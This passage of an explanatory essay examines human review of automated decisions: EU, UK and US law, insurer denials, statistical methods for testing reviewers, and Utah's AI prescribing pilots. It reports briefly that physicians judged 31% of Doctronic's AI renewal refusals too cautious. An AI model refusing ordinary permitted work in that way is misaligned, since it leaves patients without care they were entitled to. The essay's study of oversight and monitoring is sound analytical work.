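
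The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer. If an employee's click counts as human involvement, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the person it affects loses the protection of Article 22. Europe's data protection authorities anticipated this in guidance adopted in 2018. They said oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

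Courts have also examined whether the formal decision-maker really made the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases of drivers Uber had removed from its platform for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement was much more than symbolic.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise,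 the lender's decision might not have counted as automated and SCHUFA would not have counted as making one, so neither company would have had to answer fully for the refusal.

The judgment focuses on how an output affects decisions in practice, which the hiring experiment also measured. But the Court set no threshold for drawing strongly on a score, and a high acceptance rate is ambiguous evidence, because if a model is right 98% of the time, even excellent reviewers should accept almost everything it recommends. A court would learn more from what reviewers looked at, how long they took and what happened when the model was wrong.

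In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to specify when organisations may make solely automated decisions, including when a person could have made the same decision.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

UK law treats a decision as automated if its human review is only nominal. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

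The Act doesn't define "meaningful". Article 22D lets the government decide by regulation whether particular kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. This power could settle hard cases quickly, but a government could also use it to approve a weak form of review.

The UK also relaxed the rule. Organisations can now make most kinds of significant decision automatically if they tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for health and other sensitive data. A company willing to provide these safeguards therefore has less reason to add a nominal reviewer. But the safeguards apply only when human involvement isn't meaningful, so a company that wants to avoid them still has a reason to claim that its reviewers are meaningfully involved.

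### State laws on insurance denials

Some US states have rules for the situation in the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases. California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI or other software to judge medical necessity before, during or after treatment. The software must take account of the patient's medical history and circumstances and must not rely solely on data about a group. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional, not the software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and only after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the recommendation of the provider who requested the care.

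Under Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect on 1 July 2026, a medical director must individually review a claim or a request for prior approval before an insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

Both laws are much more specific than *Article 14* about what a reviewer must do. It is hard to see how a doctor could comply with either by signing 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a file. An insurer that gave each doctor 72 seconds per claim would be harder to challenge, because neither law sets a minimum time or requires insurers to measure how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations. Arizona's ban on relying "solely" on a recommendation might also allow a doctor to glance at one page of the file and then follow the software.

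State law also leaves out many patients. Federal law generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and it overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage. Lokken's family could not have relied on SB 1120 even if he had lived in California after it took effect. The federal agency in charge of Medicare Advantage told insurers in February 2024 that they may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, but that they can't end care based on the prediction alone and must first reassess the individual patient.

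### Do these rules legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies, some of which restrict solely automated decisions while others call for human discretion or meaningful human input. The policies rely on people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but experiments suggest that people mostly can't. Green argues that relying on a safeguard that doesn't work makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms that would otherwise seem unacceptable, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the employee who approved a decision when it goes wrong.

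Much of the evidence on reviewers, including the hiring experiment, supports the first step. But in three of Campagner's seven clinical data sets, clinicians working with the AI did better than either did alone, so reviewers can sometimes do what the law assumes. A law that requires review everywhere treats these cases the same as the others.

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may be involved in a decision to explain it, treat the applicant with respect, take responsibility or slow the process down, as well as to catch errors. A welfare officer who listens to an applicant and explains how to appeal may be useful even if the officer seldom improves on the algorithm. But Crootof and colleagues agree with Green that lawmakers often add a person without working out what the person is supposed to do. The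 reviewer needs time and independent evidence if the rule is meant to catch errors, but must be able to talk to the people affected if it is meant to give them an explanation.

The lawsuits suggest another reply, which is that even a requirement companies often evade can give a court something to enforce. The patients' cases against Cigna and UnitedHealth have survived largely because the companies' own documents required doctors or clinical staff to make the decisions. Without a requirement of human review, an insurer could openly let software deny claims, and patients would have to find another way to challenge it.

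But the same cases support Green too. The promise of a doctor's review may have reassured customers for years, while few of them appealed. Cigna's system ran for about a decade before reporters obtained its records, and neither case has reached trial more than three years after the first suit. The right also depends on patients suspecting a signed letter, so it does little for those who don't.

Johann Laux, who studies AI regulation, proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. For example, decisions could require more than one person, and overseers could have to justify what they do and serve for limited terms. These measures would address favouritism and carelessness better than they would address a shared bias, since panel members who had all seen the same recommendation might still all make the same mistake.

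Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. One objection is that this also relies on fallible people, and that an agency could treat the assessment as a formality, as an insurer treats review. But unlike a reviewer working through a queue, the people assessing a system have weeks to study hundreds of cases, and outsiders can check their work.

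The proposal is harder to apply to private companies, which have no voters to answer to and may want to keep their results secret. A regulator could still ask for the evidence. An insurer, for example, would then have to show that its reviewers, in the time it gives them, overturn enough wrong denials to justify relying on their review. Neither Article 14 nor the laws in California and Arizona expressly require such a test.

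## Testing reviewers and running the review system

If a regulator asked an insurer to prove that its reviewers catch wrong denials, the insurer could easily report how many recommendations the reviewers accepted and how long they took, but neither figure would show whether they would have noticed a mistake.

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that itself needs testing. An organisation first assesses how much harm the system could do if its controls failed, given everything its tools and access rights allow, and then considers how far review reduces that risk. An insurer using this method couldn't call its claims model low-risk just because a doctor signs every denial. It would first assume that the doctor approves every denial the model proposes, then lower its risk estimate only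 for the errors that tests show the doctor catches.

The framework draws on 113 documents and interviews with 18 experts, and its developers applied it to four tasks, including choosing sites for a clinical trial. They say researchers still need to check whether different assessors reach the same conclusions with it, so its advice is based mainly on expert judgement.

### Why agreement proves so little

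Suppose a model recommends 1,000 denials and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who confirms all of them without reading agrees with the model 100% of the time. A perfect reviewer overturns the 20 wrong denials and agrees 98% of the time. But a reviewer who overturns 10 wrong denials and 10 correct ones also agrees 98% of the time. With e for the AI's error rate, c for the catch rate and f for the wrongful override rate:

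agreement rate = 1 − e·c − (1 − e)f

Many combinations of c and f give the same agreement rate, so a high rate could come from either a good model with good reviewers or a mediocre model with inattentive ones.

An agreement rate also depends on what counts as agreement. In Utah, the company Doctronic has been testing an AI that renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When a physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

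Only disagreements got a second opinion, so the second figure could only be higher than the first. A second physician might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first accepted. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals too cautious. Across all cases, physicians agreed with the AI about 85% of the time. The physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review.

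It helps to know how serious the disagreements were. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, Doctronic graded its early disagreements by medical risk, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate".

The override rate is more useful when an organisation knows how often the AI is wrong. If the model is wrong on 2% of denials and reviewers override 0.5%, they can't have caught more than a quarter of its errors. But an override rate of 2% doesn't show that they caught all of them, because they may have overridden some correct denials. The comparison also fails if the error rate was measured on last year's claims and the model has since got worse.

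### Seeded errors

An organisation can measure the catch rate directly by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work queue. For example, the insurer could take an old claim that several doctors agreed it should have paid, attach a recommendation to deny it, and see whether the reviewer objects.

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors. Their catch rate is 60%, but it might have been higher or lower with a different 50. A standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is:

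(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 46% to 72%, which gives the insurer a rough estimate of the team's rate. Narrowing it to about 7 points on either side would take around 200 seeded errors. The insurer would learn very little about any one reviewer from 50 seeded errors. If ten reviewers shared them, each would get five, and the interval for someone who caught three would run from 23% to 88%.

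Seeded errors don't measure wrongful overrides, since a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 50. The insurer also has to seed claims that it knows it should deny, and it needs more of these because wrongful overrides are usually rarer. If reviewers wrongly overturn 3 of 100, the interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 8%. Even if the rate were exactly 3%, a catch rate between 46% and 72% would put the break-even error rate for the model somewhere between 4% and 6%. An insurer whose model is wrong on 5% of claims still wouldn't know whether review reduces errors.

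Airports have used seeding for decades. Software in baggage X-ray machines projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of real bags, then tells the screener that the image was a test. Airport screening is good evidence that an organisation can run such tests daily and on a large scale during live work. It is harder to establish that the tests make flights safer, because screeners encounter too few real bombs to show whether they catch more of them. Screeners may also learn to recognise the test images, which would raise their scores without making them better at finding real weapons.

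Seeding errors to test reviewers changes the work they are reviewing. If a data company adds 50 errors to a day's 5,000 invoices, of which 25 are already wrong, it triples the number of errors in the queue. Because of the prevalence effect, its checkers will probably catch a larger share of the errors than they would on an ordinary day. This helps if the company seeds errors all year, much as balanced test items helped Epping's labellers. If it seeds errors only during an annual audit, it measures its checkers when they are most alert.

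The seeded errors may also be easier to spot than the AI's own. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio for measuring this when one AI system checks software that another has written, and it works for human reviewers too:

ρ = share missed of the AI's own errors / share missed of independently seeded errors

A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer finds seeded errors and the model's own errors equally hard to catch. Suppose the insurer's reviewers miss 40% of seeded errors but 60% of the model's own. The ratio is 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5, and the reviewers catch only 40% of the model's errors, though the seeded test suggests 60%. A person who reads the AI's answer before forming a view is likely to have a ratio above 1, because the AI's own mistakes tend to look plausible. The insurer can reduce this gap by seeding mistakes that the model made on past claims.

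Reviewers should know that the queue contains tests, but not which cases are tests. Someone also has to make sure that no seeded denial reaches a patient and that nobody treats a patient based on a seeded scan.

### Cases judged without the AI

The insurer can find the model's own mistakes through random checks, in which people judge claims without seeing its output. These checks also show how well reviewers do unaided, but they measure the catch rate slowly. If the model is wrong on 2% of claims, a sample of 500 contains about ten of its errors. If reviewers had caught six of those ten during ordinary work, the confidence interval for the catch rate would run from 31% to 83%. Seeding measures the catch rate more precisely, but the seeded errors may be unrealistic. The insurer can combine the two methods by collecting real errors from the random checks over several months, seeding them, and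 calculating Ghanem's ratio once it has enough.

Some of the people who judge the sample should be doctors who don't use the model, because regular users may have picked up its biases, as people did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment.

### Time per case and later outcomes

Time per case can show that review was nominal, as it did at Cigna. But a reviewer who spends six minutes on a case may have been answering email, and some cases take an expert only seconds. Requiring a minimum time would probably teach reviewers to wait before clicking. An organization can learn more by recording whether the reviewer opened the document the decision depends on, and whether time per case falls when the queue grows.

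Later outcomes can reveal errors that the AI, the reviewer and the people judging the sample all made. The Swedish mammography trial, for example, counted cancers diagnosed after screening. But outcomes arrive late, and some never arrive, since few patients appeal against a denial. Outcomes can also mislead, as they did Vinas's physicians, because the decision affects what happens next.

### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

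On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history, and the AI scores the acne and picks one of eight topical medicines.

Accounts of the review schedule differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), which draws on the company's announcement, says a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them, and finally reviews a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. Later reviews are weekly and then monthly, and the monthly reviews cover at least 10% of prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions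 Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) also reports the monthly review, and says the second stage ends at the 500th patient.

To move to a later stage, the AI's decisions must match the physicians' at least 95% of the time, and it must miss no "hard stops". These are cases it must refuse or pass to a physician, such as when a patient is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne.

Suppose physicians find no errors at all. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is:

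p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The true error rate could still be as high as about 3% if the first 100 cases contain no errors, or about 0.6% if the first 500 contain none. If 10,000 people later used the app, an error rate of 0.6% would mean 60 unsuitable prescriptions.

Those limits assume that the physicians recognise every error. If they catch only 60%, finding no errors is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 5% after 100 cases and 1% after 500. The state describes the physicians as reviewing and approving the AI's prescriptions, which suggests that they see the AI's choice before making their own and may be swayed by it. They also presumably work from the same photographs and answers as the AI, so if a different skin disease looks like acne in a photograph, the AI and both physicians could mistake it for acne.

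The schedule works well for finding common faults but poorly for finding rare ones. If the AI chose an unsuitable cream for one patient in 20, the first 100 patients would almost certainly include an example. A fault that affects one patient in 1,000 has only about a 39% chance of occurring among the first 500, and the physician might not notice it even if it did.

The 95% agreement rule is also less strict than it sounds. A system with a true agreement rate of 92% would still have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% over 100 cases. The rule about hard stops can be tested only on patients who should trigger one, so it too may be less strict than it seems. If ten of the first 100 patients should have triggered a hard stop and the AI stopped all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

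Independent auditors are also due to stress-test the pilot's safeguards. This is a much better way to check hard stops, because the auditors can invent hundreds of pregnant or under-age patients. But it tests only whether the app responds correctly to what patients enter, not how many real patients leave out a pregnancy.

In the last stage, the value of the monthly check depends on how many people use the app. If the AI writes 200 prescriptions a month, physicians need to check only 20. If an update then raised its error rate to 5%, a month's sample would have a 36% chance of containing no errors. With 1,000 prescriptions and 100 checks, that chance would be less than 1%. While the service is small, a fixed minimum number of checks would protect patients better than a fixed percentage.

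Nolla also claims that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. Its chief medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested over 10,000 cases beforehand. Patients check in every week, and the company refers those who aren't improving to a clinician. These check-ins could reveal that a treatment isn't working, but not that the patient never needed it.

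The schedule is probably reasonable for acne creams. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and patients can stop using a cream that irritates their skin. The greatest concern is a missed hard stop, and the human checks are weakest there. The same schedule would be inadequate for a drug that could cause fatal bleeding in one patient in 500.

Counting all cases together can also hide an untested part of the system. Doctronic's pilot covered 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and originally it could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 per drug. The state has since changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medications. This is much better, but a rarely used drug in a large group could still move to lighter review based on the results for other drugs.

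### Who watches the whole system

Suppose an insurer's model starts to get 4% of denials wrong instead of 2%. A reviewer who checks 50 denials a day and catches every error would see two errors on an average day instead of one. Even before the change, that reviewer would have seen two or more on about one day in four, so the increase would be easy to miss. Across ten such reviewers, the average daily total would rise from 10 to 20. At the old error rate, a total that high would occur by chance on roughly one day in 300. Someone who added up the team's overrides could therefore detect a change that individual reviewers could easily miss.

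Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects single outputs, as when a radiologist changes a report. In systemic oversight, someone looks for declining performance across many cases and can retrain the model or change how people use it. In compliance oversight, someone such as a hospital's compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties, and may order retraining after reports from patients. They stress that an organisation has to assign these roles explicitly, because oversight doesn't arise by itself.

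The experts Burugupalli and colleagues interviewed also thought that responsibility can't rest with technical staff alone. Engineers may notice that a model's inputs have changed, but a claims manager is more likely to know that a new treatment has become standard. Under the framework, organisations also decide in advance which events require fresh testing. An insurer could sensibly test again when the policy's wording changes or when it adopts a new version of the model, since a reviewer who was good at catching the old model's mistakes may be worse at catching the new one's.

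Someone also needs to be responsible for reviewers' workload. A reviewer who has six hours a day and needs six minutes per case can review at most 60 cases a day. The organisation has to decide beforehand what happens to cases above that limit. Otherwise, reviewers will probably fit them in by reading faster.

### Who can stop it

In Utah, a company must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure to the state within 24 hours. The AI then has to stop prescribing alone, and physicians go back to checking every prescription. The state can also end a pilot at any time and for any reason.

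These rules deal well with sudden, obvious harm, but a slow rise in ordinary mistakes might never trigger them. The fallback also requires more reviewers. A company that reviews 10% of its prescriptions would immediately need ten times as much reviewing capacity or have to stop accepting patients.

Reviewers can object strongly to a system without having the power to stop it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter about Doctronic's pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The board wanted the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

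But the objections did change the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), issued about two weeks later, proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from Doctronic's list. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would also have to ask about signs of bleeding, recent use of drugs such as aspirin, and planned surgery, and refer the patient to a physician if any answer was yes. The state has since removed flecainide and another drug, butalbital. When Nolla applied, it met the board before winning approval. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee Nolla's prescription reviews.

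The memorandum is a good model for how disagreements should reach a developer because it turned general worries about safety into particular drugs, questions and deadlines. On their own, developers may pay more attention to some disagreements than to others. After physicians judged many of the AI's refusals too cautious, Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more. That may be right, but the company also gains from approvals, so someone outside it should make sure complaints about unsafe renewals get the same attention.

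### One arrangement for the claims queue

The insurance reviewer described at the start had a queue of recommended denials, a short reason for each and a button to confirm them. Suppose the model recommends 400 denials a day, or 8,000 in a month of 20 working days, and 2% are wrong. The table shows one way to run the queue.

| Part | Arrangement | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | The reviewer sees the policy rule, the evidence that seems to be missing and the full file, but no recommendation. About 40 claims a day that the model would pay are mixed in, so that being in the queue isn't a hint. | Evidence from an experiment on mental health emergencies, in which flags without recommendations did not pass on an AI's bias. Nobody has tested this on claims. |
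| Outside information | The reviewer can phone the patient's doctor before deciding. | Judgement |
| Workload | Each reviewer handles at most 60 claims a day. Others wait, and the insurer pays any that wait more than ten days. | The cap is arithmetic. Six minutes per claim is a guess, which the insurer should replace with measured reading times. |
| Incentives | Denying and paying both require a one-sentence reason. Managers don't rank reviewers by claims closed. | Mostly judgement, though experiments show that incentives affect how carefully people check. |
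| Seeded claims | Every month includes 50 claims in which the "missing" evidence is in the file, and 100 that the insurer should deny. | Statistics, plus evidence from cell labelling that the mix of test items affects what people miss. The numbers are judgement. |
| Sample without AI | People judge 100 recommended denials a month from the file alone. An outside doctor settles disagreements with the model. | Statistics. It also gives reviewers some unaided practice, whose value is unproven. |
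| Patterns | An analyst counts denials every week by treatment, illness and group of patients. | Evidence from hiring, where people who judged cases one by one reproduced a model's bias. |
| Patients | The letter lists the missing evidence and gives the number of someone who can reverse the decision. An outside doctor also rechecks 50 random denials each quarter. | Low reported appeal rates are a reason not to rely on appeals. The rest is judgement. |
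| Developer | The analyst sends repeated faults to the developer, who must reply within a week. The insurer tests every fix on past mistakes before using it. | Judgement, in line with the 2026 frameworks |

The medical director and the head of quality can each suspend the model alone, but restarting it requires both. They must suspend it if the monthly sample contains six or more wrong denials. At the normal error rate of 2%, that would happen by chance about once in five years. If the rate rose to 8%, the rule would have an 82% chance of triggering a suspension in the first month. If it rose to 4%, the chance would be 21% a month, so the analyst would also have to watch the total over several months. These probabilities are calculated, but the threshold of six is a judgement about how many false alarms the insurer will tolerate.

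While the model is suspended, reviewers will work from the files alone and process fewer claims, so the insurer will pay the smallest ones without review.

If reviewers catch 60% of the wrong denials and wrongly overturn 3% of the correct ones, they will save about 96 patients a month from a wrong denial and approve about 235 claims that the insurer should have denied. Review would then cause more errors than it corrects, but it would still be worthwhile if a wrong denial is at least two and a half times as bad as an unjustified payment. Someone whose insurer has refused to pay for cancer treatment would surely think it is, but the question of how much weight the insurer should give to its own money cannot be settled by experiment.

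Nobody has tested all these parts together. The insurer could start by giving the new arrangement to a random half of its reviewers while the others keep the old screen. Both groups would get the same seeded claims, and after a few months the insurer could compare their catch rates and wrongful override rates.

With the extra claims and tests, the full system needs eight reviewers a day, whereas a company like Cigna might have used a few minutes of one doctor's time. If eight reviewers cost more than the denials save, the insurer can send fewer claims to the queue and pay the small ones automatically.
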